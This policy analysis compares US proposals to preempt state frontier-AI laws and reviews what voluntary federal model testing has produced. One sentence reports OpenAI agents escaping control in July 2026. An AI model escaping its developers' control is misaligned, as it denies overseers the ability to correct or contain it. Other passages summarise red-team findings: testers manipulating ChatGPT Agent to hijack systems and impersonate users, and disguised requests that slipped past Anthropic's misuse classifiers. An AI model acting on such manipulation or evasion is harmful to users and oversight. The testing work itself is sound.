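A third group would let Congress preempt state frontier AI laws only after replacing them with federal duties at least as strong on the same subjects. State rules would give way for all developers at once, not just those that volunteered for tests, and the federal rules would be mandatory for developers above a certain size.

The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that Congress does not typically preempt state law without a federal replacement, and that writing the federal rule often helps clarify which state powers should be preempted.

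The position gained ground after April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities. Representative Lori Trahan wrote that she decided to negotiate with her Republican colleague Jay Obernolte because of Mythos. Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat willing to support preemption. On June 4 they released their 269-page draft of the Great American AI Act. By then OpenAI had also endorsed binding federal duties, and Anthropic did so within a week. The two companies disagreed about how strong those duties should be and how much state law they should preempt.

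### Federal capacity

In *Congress Should Do Something*, an analysis for the Institute for Law & AI, Charlie Bullock (2026) argues that the federal government needs to start learning how to regulate AI before it knows how much regulation it will need. AI may have extremely serious consequences for national security within ten years, and possibly within two. If it does, only the federal government will have the resources and the constitutional standing to respond. No agency can acquire the necessary expertise in a few months, so Congress should begin building it now.

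Supporters of OpenAI's 2025 offer also appealed to federal expertise, but they meant classified knowledge and the ability to run tests. Bullock is more interested in the capacity to write and enforce detailed rules. His main example is Illinois's audit requirement. State law requires auditors to follow generally accepted standards and have "demonstrated competence", but gives no agency explicit power to say what that means. Each AI company chooses and pays its own auditor, so Bullock expects auditors to compete for clients by causing them as little trouble as possible.

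The House draft would let the federal testing institute license auditors, revoke their licenses and write conflict-of-interest rules for them. Congress would move the institute out of NIST, make it a regulator and authorize $100 million a year for it, ten times its reported budget.

Bullock makes a similar point about California's SB 53. xAI complies with it by publishing a safety framework that describes its practices only briefly and in general terms. California has no realistic way to demand more. Under the House draft, the Commerce Department could set a minimum quality for these frameworks.

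All this assumes that federal officials would use their powers. Bullock concedes that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has generally been skeptical of AI safety concerns, but thinks a statute would still be worth having because a later scare could make the government willing to enforce it. That is a good reason to create the federal powers early, but a weaker reason to preempt state law at the same time, because no one would be enforcing AI rules if the federal regulator were inactive.

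Bullock also cites the export controls that took Anthropic's models offline in June 2026 as an example of what happens without a statute. The controls formally barred only foreign nationals from using the company's Fable 5 model. Whether or not the danger justified them, officials improvised with powers that Congress had not designed for AI, and Anthropic got no due process. Bullock expects more such episodes if Congress does nothing.

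### One-to-one preemption

Bullock would accept what he calls one-to-one preemption, in which Congress would replace state catastrophic-risk laws that require audits, transparency and incident reports with robust federal versions of the same three requirements. He calls this "a very reasonable compromise" and thinks most AI safety advocates who oppose the House draft would drop their opposition if the draft clearly did only that.

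The draft would go further and, for three years, bar states from enforcing any law "specifically regulating" the development of an AI model. Development covers nearly everything a developer does before deployment, including choosing training objectives, training and fine-tuning the model, and deciding whether it is safe enough to release. States could still enforce laws that apply to businesses generally and laws on what happens after deployment.

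No existing preemption statute uses the phrase "specifically regulating", so its reach is uncertain. A court could apply a facial test and strike down a state law only if its text singles out AI development. Or it could apply a functional test and strike down any law that in effect regulates AI development, whatever its wording.

Bullock expects courts to apply the functional test, because they have read comparable clauses that way. In *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012), California had banned the sale of certain pork, while a federal statute barred states from regulating the operation of slaughterhouses. The Supreme Court held that the sales ban functioned as a command to slaughterhouses, so it was preempted. Otherwise, a state could impose any rule on slaughterhouses by calling it a rule about sales.

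On this reading, Texas would almost certainly lose its ban on developing AI systems intended to produce child sexual abuse material. The effect on an Idaho chatbot law is less clear, because it raises the same dispute over deployment and training as California's AB 1064. The draft's frontier safety duties would not replace the protections children lost.

Some commentators think the clause would apply only to the three state frontier laws. Bullock suggests that if Obernolte and Trahan agree, they could say so in an amendment.

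He worries most that the House draft would block future state laws through 2029. Existing state laws are deliberately modest, and he expects states to pass stronger ones as the dangers become harder to deny. Congress has found it much harder than states have to pass AI laws, so he fears that a decent federal framework from 2026 would stay in place long after it had become inadequate. He considers the draft's federal duties the best anyone had publicly introduced, but he judges the draft as written harmful on balance.

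### OpenAI's 2026 blueprint

In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, published on June 2, 2026, OpenAI asked Congress to make testing compulsory. Fifteen months earlier, it had proposed relief from state law for companies that volunteered for testing. OpenAI calls its new approach "reverse federalism", in which states try out rules first and settle on a common model, which Congress then adopts nationwide and builds on.

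OpenAI's list of federal duties largely follows the laws of California, New York and Illinois. Developers would publish safety frameworks, report critical incidents and protect whistleblowers, and large ones would pay for a yearly independent audit. They would also have to secure the weights of unreleased models. The company no longer asked for broad liability protections. It wrote that liability rules should preserve accountability for severe harms and "should not provide blanket safe harbors".

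The compulsory tests would begin once the institute had enough staff and expertise. Developers of the most capable models would then have to let it evaluate each model before public release. The institute would examine the model's capabilities and safeguards and recommend improvements, but it could not approve or block the release. The developer would decide that, and would have to publish the findings and explain how it had responded to them.

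Congress would also set a deadline for the institute. If the institute missed it for any reason, including a lack of staff or hardware, the developer could release the model without penalty.

This fills several gaps in the 2025 offer, which did not define participation or require anyone to publish results, but the deadline creates a new one. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan 2026), a critique for the Institute for Security and Technology that shares its title with OpenAI's document, points out that the requirement would bind companies only as far as the testing institute's capacity allowed. If five developers submitted models in the same month and the institute had the staff to test only three, the other two models could legally go on sale untested.

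Khan would give the institute a time-limited extension in such cases. OpenAI's concern is reasonable, because an agency with no deadline could block a release by working slowly, in effect using a veto that Congress had not granted. A single extension of fixed length would address that concern and still give the testers a chance to finish.

In return for these duties, Congress would preempt state laws "that seek to regulate the same frontier safety risks". States could still legislate on subjects such as protecting young people, electricity and AI education. Khan warns that unless Congress defined that phrase precisely, courts would have to do so over years of litigation.

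Preempting by risk is also broader than Bullock's one-to-one exchange, which replaces a state duty only with a matching federal one. If New York let a state agency halt the release of a model that could help terrorists make a virus, OpenAI's framework would preempt that law because it covers biological risks, even though OpenAI opposes giving any federal agency the same power. Under one-to-one preemption, New York could keep its law until Congress created a federal equivalent.

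### Anthropic's conditions

Anthropic wanted more in return for preemption. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in June 2026 that the government should require frontier models to pass rigorous testing, as it does with cars, airplanes and drugs. He thought the release of a model that failed should be "blocked or reversed", according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

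The framework that Anthropic (2026) published that month would cover developers whose models take more than 10^25 operations to train, a tenth of the state laws' threshold. To be covered, a developer would also have to earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. Covered developers would test their models for four dangers: biological weapons, offensive hacking, loss of control of AI systems, and automated research that could make the other three worse. Each developer would publish a risk report at least every six months, and an independent evaluator would publish a review of it.

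Anthropic offered several ways to give an agency power over releases, and said the choice among them was very much open to debate. In one version, the agency could act if a developer skipped a required report, used an unqualified evaluator or denied the evaluator enough time and access. It could also act if the developer's own risk assessment or the independent evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophe. The agency could impose fines, bar the company from deploying more models until it fixed the problem, or in extreme cases restrict a model already in use.

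To prevent abuse, Congress could bar the agency from acting on its own judgment of a model's danger, or require it to go to court for each remedy. Under the first safeguard, the agency could do nothing about a danger that government scientists had spotted but the company and its evaluator had both missed. That would make the quality of evaluators more important. Anthropic acknowledged that companies might shop for lenient ones, and suggested that agencies rate evaluators and assign the best of them at random.

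Anthropic's terms on state law are also stricter than OpenAI's. In a statement quoted in The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*, the company opposes preemption unless Congress passes a law "at least as strong as the framework we are proposing today". Even then, Anthropic wants Congress to displace state law only for the specific functions it takes over, such as testing for catastrophic risk or licensing evaluators, and courts to resolve doubtful cases in favor of the states. Under its proposal, a company that followed the federal rules would get no immunity or safe harbor from state law, so people injured by its model could still sue it.

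OpenAI's blueprint would probably fail Anthropic's test, because only the fear of bad publicity and later lawsuits could stop a dangerous release under it. Congress doesn't have to accept one company's proposal as the measure of a good law, but Anthropic has at least stated in advance what would count as a fair replacement.

Amodei extended the idea in November 2026 in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators stationed inside the companies. Under his plan, the government could block risky training. He also wanted companies to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture".

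### The FRONTIER Act

On July 23, 2026, Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill based on the frontier provisions of their draft. Two Republicans and two Democrats joined them, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Rep. Obernolte's office, 2026). One of the Democrats, Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia, called the bill "not perfect" and only a first step.

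The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts developers of models above 10^26 operations into three tiers, and each tier also carries the duties of the ones below it:

- All frontier developers publish a transparency report with each new model and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours.
- Large developers, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, also publish and follow a safety framework and hire an auditor every year to check that they have followed it.
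- Very large developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, also hire a federally licensed verification organization to judge whether their precautions are good enough.

The yearly auditor could find that a company had kept weak promises, while the licensed verifier must judge whether the company's precautions are adequate. The bill defines adequate precautions as those that ensure a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The verifier reports at least every six months. The company then has 14 days to describe what it has done or plans to do about any recommendations, and the verifier has another week to say whether that is enough.

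Bullock had criticized the June draft because a developer could hire an auditor, hand over its records and then ignore the advice. The FRONTIER Act does not expressly require a company to follow a verifier's recommendations either, but it adds a requirement that a verifier tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours of finding an imminent catastrophic risk. The Secretary can then suspend the model's development, release or internal use.

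A first order can take effect immediately and lasts up to 45 days. To keep the restriction in place, the Secretary must make a written finding and issue a final order, which lasts 90 days and can be renewed with a new finding. The company can demand a hearing where the Secretary must justify the order, but it cannot go to court until the order is final, except to bring constitutional claims. Violations carry penalties of up to $10 million a day, and willful violations can bring prison sentences of up to ten years.

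These orders would be the only lawful way for federal officials, including the president, to restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. The government could not use export controls on that ground to repeat its June action against Anthropic. The bill thus protects companies from improvised federal action as well as from state law.

The incident rules are in some respects tougher than California's. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model counts as an incident even if nobody is hurt. The escape of OpenAI's agents in July 2026 would probably have qualified. Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican and a sponsor, said that escape "shouldn't stay behind closed doors".

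#### What states would lose and keep

The bill's ban on "new substantive obligations" for AI developers covers only risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. California and Illinois could probably keep their whistleblower protections, since retaliation against employees falls outside all three areas.

This is close to the exchange Bullock wanted, but the federal duties apply only to frontier developers, while the ban on state rules protects anyone who builds or owns an AI model. Suppose a company that has trained a frontier model earns $600 million a year and has spent $900 million on AI over three years. California treats it as a large developer and requires it to publish a safety framework. Under the federal bill, it would fall $100 million short of the large tier, so neither federal nor state law would require it to publish one.

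The computing threshold raises a similar problem. The state laws use the same threshold, so the bill's threshold would not remove any existing duty. But if developers learned to build dangerous models with less computing power, states could not require disclosures about them. Federal officials could not lower the threshold by rule either, because the bill only lets them raise it.

The word "new" is also ambiguous. California could argue that its duties are not new because it enacted them in 2025. Companies could reply that "new" means additional to the federal duties, and point to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office, which describes the clause as targeting laws such as SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. Congress could settle this by naming the laws in the statute. Unlike the June draft, which had a three-year limit, the clause has no expiry date, so a later Congress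 would have to act to give states these powers back.

States would gain a role in federal enforcement. Their attorneys general could choose to receive companies' reports and could sue developers that broke the transparency, audit or verification rules. That meets one of the conditions that Colorado's attorney general set for accepting preemption. However, if the US attorney general sued over the same violations, a state's case would have to pause until the federal one ended, and a cheap federal settlement could end the state's case too. States also could not seek an emergency order, so if the Secretary of Commerce decided not to act on a warning, nobody else could seek one.

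The FRONTIER Act gives the testing institute no role. A new under secretary of commerce for AI security would write the rules and license the verifiers, and private organizations would do the regular assessments. The June draft would have established the institute in law and funded it, but the Act does neither. Congress would therefore be displacing state law in return for reports and private reviews, without the federal testing that was part of the exchange OpenAI proposed in 2025.

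### When state rules would end and federal ones begin

Even a well-matched exchange can leave a period with no rules, which Khan identified as the most acute risk in OpenAI's blueprint. Congress can preempt state law with a single sentence, but the federal evaluations depend on methods, definitions and qualified assessors that do not yet exist. For example, there is no accepted way to measure loss of control or how far AI is speeding up its own development. Khan compares the problem with a 2022 federal law on reporting cyberattacks, which four years later still had no settled definition of the incidents that companies must report.

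OpenAI wrote that preemption should come with the federal framework "in place", which could mean that the state laws stay until the new system works. It could also mean that they end when the president signs the bill. The FRONTIER Act gives no separate starting date for its preemption clause, so that clause would take effect on signing. If the president signed it on March 1, 2027, the rest would follow in stages:

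- **March 1, 2027:** The limits on state law begin. The Secretary can issue emergency orders, and developers owe a transparency report with each new frontier model.
- **August 28, 2027:** This is the deadline for the main federal rules and for a channel through which companies report incidents.
- **March 1, 2028:** Large developers must have published their safety frameworks and hired their first auditors.
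- **A year after the first suitable verifier gets its license:** Very large developers must have hired a verifier. If the first license came in December 2027, they would have until December 2028.

If the clause displaced SB 53 at once, a large developer could spend a year with no legal duty to publish a safety framework or follow one. A company that discovered the theft of its model's weights in May 2027 might have no state regulator to notify and no federal reporting channel, although it would have to alert law enforcement within 24 hours if lives were in imminent danger. The major developers would probably leave their frameworks online, since several had published them before any state required it, but they could legally weaken them during that year.

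The federal deadlines could also slip. The Commerce Department missed its deadline for listing onerous state AI laws, and the new rules would be much harder to write than that list. Congress could avoid a gap with neither state nor federal duties by keeping each state duty in force until the matching federal duty takes effect.

The June draft has a milder form of the same weakness. Its licensed audits would start within a year of enactment, so up to a third of the three-year preemption period could pass before the first federal audit.

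### How the proposals compare

| Proposal | Is testing mandatory? | Can the government stop a release? | Ceiling or floor? | Is relief tied to testing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint | Yes, by the institute, once it has the capacity | No | Ceiling for frontier safety risks | No |
| Anthropic's June 2026 framework | Yes, by the developer, with an independent evaluation | Yes, though Anthropic left the method open | Ceiling, only for functions that a strong federal law takes over | No |
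| Great American AI Act draft | Private audits are, but federal testing is voluntary | No express power, though courts could order companies to comply | Ceiling for three years on laws "specifically regulating" development | No |
| FRONTIER Act | Private reviews are for the largest developers, but no federal test is | Yes, for an imminent catastrophic risk | Ceiling in three areas, with no expiry date | No |

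Unlike OpenAI's 2025 offer, these proposals would not exempt a company from state law in return for submitting a model for testing (see the last column). The Great American AI Act draft includes a voluntary federal testing program, which the Future of Privacy Forum describes as open to companies that sell general-purpose models, AI agents and robots that use such models. But joining the program would not affect how much relief a company gets from state law.

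Two Senate bills would make testing compulsory. The AI Risk Evaluation Act, from Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal, would require developers to submit their most advanced models for testing and risk assessment before deployment, according to an opinion piece in Fortune (2026). In July 2026, Democrat Mark Warner introduced the Secure AI Development Act, which would set up a framework for testing frontier models before deployment, Tech Policy Press (2026) reported. The Senate's September draft, which would let the federal government block unsafe models, is closer to Anthropic's position than to OpenAI's.

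The differences matter most when a developer finds a danger late. The developer in the earlier example learns ten days before a launch that its model can help a novice produce a pathogen. Under OpenAI's blueprint, the institute might find the same problem and recommend better safeguards. The developer could still launch on schedule, but it would have to publish the finding and defend its decision. If the institute had missed its deadline, there might be no finding to publish.

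Under Anthropic's framework, an agency could seek to stop the launch because the company's own assessment had found a significant risk. The FRONTIER Act would also allow this if the Secretary of Commerce found out in time. A dangerous test result is not a "critical safety incident", so the company would not have to report it within 72 hours. The Secretary would have to hear about it from the licensed verifier, which only the largest developers must hire. The verifier would have access to the company's records but might not look at the new results before the launch.

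### Prospects in the next Congress

Congress has enacted none of these proposals. The Great American AI Act never advanced beyond a discussion draft. The FRONTIER Act became H.R. 9925 and went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee, where it was still pending in September 2026, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and sponsors would have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed by then.

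They would do so in a Congress with Democratic majorities. In June, Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026) predicted that if Democrats won the House, their own AI framework would probably replace Trahan's deal with Obernolte as the basis for legislation. House Democrats' AI commission had already said that the June draft "does not meet the enormity of the moment". Trahan herself also departed from that deal when she called for floor preemption in November.

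A federal floor would remove most of the problems with matching state and federal duties. Illinois could keep its audits if the federal ones were weaker, and California could cover companies just below the federal spending threshold. There would be little risk of a gap because each state law would stay in force until a stricter federal rule replaced it.

But a floor also gives companies less reason to support a federal law. The Carnegie Endowment found that Congress tends to act when an industry fears multiplying state requirements more than any single federal rule. A floor would let states keep adding requirements. Some developers may support federal duties anyway. Anthropic, for example, would rather leave states free to legislate than accept a weak federal law. But OpenAI asks in its blueprint for "a single national framework", which a floor would not provide.

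Neither party can pass most legislation alone, because it needs 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster. When Republicans were seeking a moratorium on state AI laws, the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) calculated that they needed seven Democratic senators. From January, Democrats will need Republican votes, as well as Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto. Trump wants light federal rules that preempt state laws. Each party can therefore block what the other wants most, which makes a compromise like the FRONTIER Act possible, though not necessarily likely.

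Opinion on preemption does not divide neatly by party either. Of the 203 state legislators who asked Congress in June to remove it from the House draft, 98 were Republicans. The Fortune piece argues that the country needs a federal framework and that Congress should not let this one dispute block it.

Delay also increases the number of state laws in force that Congress would displace. The June draft would have displaced only one, but New York's and Illinois's frontier laws take effect at the start of 2027, so the next Congress will face three.

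## What voluntary federal testing has delivered so far

No company has yet received relief from state law in exchange for sharing its models, so the institute's work since 2024 is the best available evidence on whether companies need that incentive. Companies shared their models largely by choice until June 2026, when the government restricted releases by two leading developers. It is harder to tell whether cooperation since then has been voluntary.

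### The evaluation record

NIST said the institute had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 5, 2026, including some of unreleased advanced models. The total includes tests done before and after release. NIST did not break the total down by developer or say how many tests led a company to change something.

The institute has published few of the results. In late 2024, when it was still called the AI Safety Institute, it and its British counterpart published joint pre-deployment evaluations of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. The model evaluations NIST lists from after the institute was renamed in June 2025 are of Chinese systems.

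One of these shows what an independent tester can add. DeepSeek's technical report indicated that its V4 model was competitive with leading American models. NIST reported that V4 did worse on several tests missing from DeepSeek's report, including tests of reasoning, software engineering and hacking. The institute chose its benchmarks before it had any results, so it could not pick the ones that made V4 look bad. But the evaluation is weak evidence about voluntary cooperation, because anyone can download V4 and test it without an agreement.

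In June 2026, administration officials told the institute to pause public reports on its model reviews while they carried out a new executive order, according to a Wall Street Journal story described in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The Journal's sources expected the institute to keep testing models and working with other agencies.

The institute did publish at least one more evaluation that summer. On July 23, a week after the Chinese company Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3, it and the British institute released the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (NIST, 2026). In a simulated attack on a corporate network, Kimi K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, while the best American models completed 28.5. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting such attacks. The release may have been an exception to the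 pause, or the pause may already have ended.

The public can therefore read more about Chinese models than about the American ones that companies submitted under their agreements. Some of that secrecy protects trade secrets and unreleased products. The secrecy also means most of what is known about the agreements' results comes from the companies.

### Weaknesses found in OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems

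On September 12, 2025, both companies described their work with the American and British institutes. OpenAI's example was ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks on a computer for its user. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), early access helped the American institute's staff understand how the system worked, and they later tried to break into the released version.

The testers found two previously unknown security flaws. At first they thought the flaws were useless to an attacker, but then found a way to exploit them by also manipulating the agent. A skilled attacker could have taken control of the computer systems the agent was using and impersonated the user on websites the user had logged into. The attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of hearing about them.

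The repair was quick and useful, and no law required it. However, OpenAI's account suggests the testers found the flaws after launch, so early access did not prevent the company from releasing a vulnerable product.

Anthropic let both institutes test its classifiers for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. These programs screen conversations for attempts to misuse a model. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that testers found several ways to disguise harmful requests or mislead the classifiers, some before deployment and some after. The company patched some of these weaknesses. In one case it redesigned its safeguards because a simple patch would not have stopped similar attacks.

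Anthropic did not date individual repairs, so it is unclear how many it finished before release. It also credited the two institutes together, which makes it impossible to say how much the American one contributed.

Anthropic supplied the testers with versions of its models that had no safeguards, internal documents about how the safeguards worked, and the scores its classifiers gave to each attempted attack. Its staff were in touch with the testers every day during critical periods. In its March 2025 proposal, OpenAI did not promise any of this in return for preemption.

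OpenAI gave the British institute similarly deep access to its protections against biological misuse. Beginning in May 2025, British testers sent the company more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports, and they met with the company about once a week through the release of GPT-5 in August. OpenAI responded by changing its products, how it enforced its rules and how it trained its classifiers. The British government cannot exempt companies from California law, so OpenAI must have had other reasons to cooperate.

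These accounts probably give too favorable a picture, because the companies chose which findings to describe and both wanted to present the partnerships as a success. A company would be unlikely to write about a serious warning it had ignored. The institute endorsed the accounts in NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025), which credits its work with "concrete security improvements" but refers readers to the companies' posts for the details.

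The institute's resources also limit what it can find. NIST described its staff as leading scientists in machine learning and cybersecurity but gave no headcount. If one specialist costs $250,000 a year including overheads, the institute's reported budget of $10 million would pay for 40 people and leave nothing for computing. Anthropic found that testers uncovered more complex weaknesses by working with its systems over a long period than in single evaluations. A small staff can give a few models that much attention, but probably not every major release from five developers.

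### The executive order of June 2, 2026

President Trump's June order set up a second channel for early access, separate from the institute's agreements. The text appears in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave the Treasury Department, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to design a process with the following steps:

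1. The agencies develop classified benchmarks that measure how good a model is at hacking.
2. The director of the NSA decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
3. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building is covered.
4. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners".
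5. The developer and the government choose those partners together, partly to help protect critical infrastructure such as power grids.

The 30 days come before release to the trusted partners, so the public could wait longer. Press reports often mistakenly describe the period as 30 days before public release. The length was a compromise. According to the lobbying firm BGR (2026), a May draft allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials had wanted 14.

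The order covers only hacking ability, whereas the institute also tests whether AI models can help with biological and chemical weapons. The order does not name the institute and gives the Commerce Department only a consulting role. According to the Journal, some officials thought the order assigned other agencies work that the institute was already doing.

Trump also included a clause providing that nothing in that section of the order authorizes a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The clause does not stop agencies from using powers that Congress has given them in other laws, and a later section expressly preserves those powers. Companies also cannot enforce the order in court. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used one of those statutory powers against Anthropic.

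### The restrictions on Anthropic and OpenAI

On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public that week. Because the company could not reliably check its users' nationality, it disabled both models for everyone within hours.

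Commerce relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows it to require licenses for exports of sensitive technology. Under the rules, giving a foreign national access to such technology can count as an export even inside the United States. A letter published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026) described the order as an apparently significant new use of these powers on advanced AI.

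The government and Anthropic described the danger differently. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to a Reuters story in Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards. The company said it had reviewed the method and found that it exposed only minor software flaws, which other public models could also find. Both accounts could be true, since a weakness that looks minor to a developer may worry intelligence officials. The government has not published the evidence that would settle the question.

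In the weeks before Fable's launch, the US government, the British institute and private organizations had helped Anthropic test the safeguards for thousands of hours in total. Taking part in these voluntary tests did not protect the company from an order to withdraw the model.

Commerce lifted the restrictions in stages. On June 26, it allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 to a list of approved organizations. In its letter, the department noted that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" for the models, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Commerce lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and Fable returned the next day.

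By then Anthropic had agreed to add classifiers against harmful hacking, which temporarily sent some ordinary coding work to an older model. According to MeriTalk, it also promised the government access to models and safeguards before release, information about misuse, and resources for joint safety research. Quartz (2026) described the early access as an expansion of the access Anthropic's government partners already had. Through eighteen days of export controls, the government had thus obtained something close to what OpenAI's 2025 proposal offered in exchange for preemption.

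In late June, two White House offices asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to a small set of government-approved partners at first. This was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026).

OpenAI agreed, and on June 26 it began a limited preview, sending customers' names to the government for feedback. It said the model had not crossed OpenAI's "critical" threshold for cyber risk, and that the company did not want government control over access to become the "long-term default" (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*).

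The institute then ran more tests, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. On July 7 the company announced that it would release the model to everyone two days later. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) cites a source who said the administration had approved the release. It also cites a White House official who denied this, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that release decisions belong entirely to the companies.

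### The unpublished framework

At the start of August, the administration finished the framework required by the June order but did not disclose its contents. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that officials had classified the benchmarks and thresholds but not the framework itself. *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (Axios, 2026) reported on August 4 that the order does not require publication and that the White House planned to give the details only to participating companies.

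Some developers helped shape the White House's AI model evaluation framework. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic reviewed a draft and submitted edits in late July, according to a Politico report cited by Fortune (2026). On August 4, officials went over the framework with a larger group that included Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and several smaller companies (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*).

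The framework reportedly leaves out open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, though Axios confirmed only that such models came up at the August meeting. Leaving them out would be a serious gap because a developer cannot recall weights once people have copied them. A federal test could prevent a dangerous model from spreading only before release.

Secrecy may also reduce participation. People in the industry worried that companies left out of the briefing would not volunteer because they knew too little about the framework, according to Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026). A company can hardly judge whether to hand over an unreleased model if it has not seen the rules for protecting that model. The government could attract such companies by publishing those rules, which would give up much less than preempting state law.

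In a September 9 letter from Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), 28 organizations asked Trump to release the framework. They ranged from the progressive Center for American Progress to the conservative Americans for Prosperity. They accepted that the government might have good reasons to withhold some portions, but wanted to see the framework's standards, requirements and structure. They also worried that rules shared only with the largest companies would disadvantage smaller and open-source developers. The framework was still unpublished when CBS News reported on it the next day.

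Five Democratic senators, Kirsten Gillibrand, Adam Schiff, Mark Warner, Christopher Coons and Mark Kelly, had also complained to the administration in an August 3 letter (Office of Sen. Schiff, 2026). They accepted that the June restrictions might have had sound security reasons, but objected that officials had imposed them secretly and unpredictably. They said this could persuade customers to choose Chinese models that Washington could not suddenly switch off.

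The senators wanted Congress to write a public framework into law. In the meantime, they asked which officials decide that a model is too dangerous, whether outside experts can take part in the tests, and how a company can challenge a decision. Two days later, Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, sent the Treasury secretary questions about federal oversight of unreleased models, according to his office's *Sen. Banks Recommends Oversight of Unreleased AI Models* (2026).

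### Volunteering under the threat of an order

As the White House says, no law requires a developer to share a model or wait for approval. But a company deciding whether to volunteer in July 2026 knew that Commerce had just taken a competitor's best models off the market in a single evening, and it had no published standard for judging what might prompt another such order.

Critics think this amounts to compulsion. Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, told Fortune that the government was turning existing powers into "effectively a backdoor licensing regime". Dean Ball, who had joined OpenAI by August, called it an informal licensing system without consistent rules. The senators seem to have had the same concern, since they asked what legal authority officials rely on when they tell a company to modify a model, including when they raise the prospect of export controls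 if the company refuses.

OpenAI described its staged release as voluntary, and the law did not require it, but the company agreed to it two weeks after Anthropic's models went offline. OpenAI might have cooperated anyway, since it had worked with the institute for almost two years and wanted to launch soon. Nobody outside the negotiations can tell how much the order against Anthropic influenced OpenAI's decision.

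It is unclear whether the threat encourages developers to cooperate. Anthropic had let the government test its safeguards, and the government still issued an order against it. Another developer could conclude that sharing a model brings little protection, or even gives officials evidence they could use to restrict it. Nothing public suggests that the order against Anthropic came from a voluntary test, but a cautious lawyer might advise a client to share less. Clear rules on how the government may use test results would reduce that fear without changing any state law.

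White House offices asked OpenAI to stage its release, and the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic. These delays did not come from the testing agreements. The public record contains no case in which the institute recommended a delay and a company agreed solely because of the test results.

### Whether companies need preemption to take part

This record rules out the strongest version of the supporters' argument, that developers would not take part without preemption. It does not show whether preemption would give testers more access or bring in developers that have not taken part.

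The evidence from before June 2026 is more useful on this point, because companies had less reason to fear federal restrictions. Even then, outside pressure was growing. Axios noted that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed their agreements in May a day after reports that the White House planned closer oversight, possibly including clearance of new models before release. In July, Google said it had given the government early access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model, according to Forlini.

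| Date | What companies did | Known federal pressure at the time |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | OpenAI and Anthropic signed testing agreements | None |
| 2025 | Both let government testers attack their products and safeguards | None |
| May 2026 | Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements | Reports that the White House was considering clearance before release |
| June 2026 | Anthropic promised more early access to future models | Export controls on its two best models |
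| June and July 2026 | OpenAI staged the release of GPT-5.6 and supported further tests | A White House request |
| July 2026 | Google gave early access to 3.5 Flash Cyber | Recent restrictions on two competitors |

In September, the companies that signed the White House accord also accepted independent audits and stronger internal controls without getting preemption in return. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes the accord as a continuation of self-regulation. It may have added little burden for some of the companies, since they will soon need audits under Illinois law anyway. The companies can also abandon the accord more easily than a legal commitment, because it is only morally binding.

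The earliest cooperation is limited as evidence in a different way, because the companies that worked with the institute in 2024 and 2025 had no state requirements for frontier AI to avoid. A developer that shared its models voluntarily then might share considerably more in 2027 if that would exempt it from an Illinois audit.

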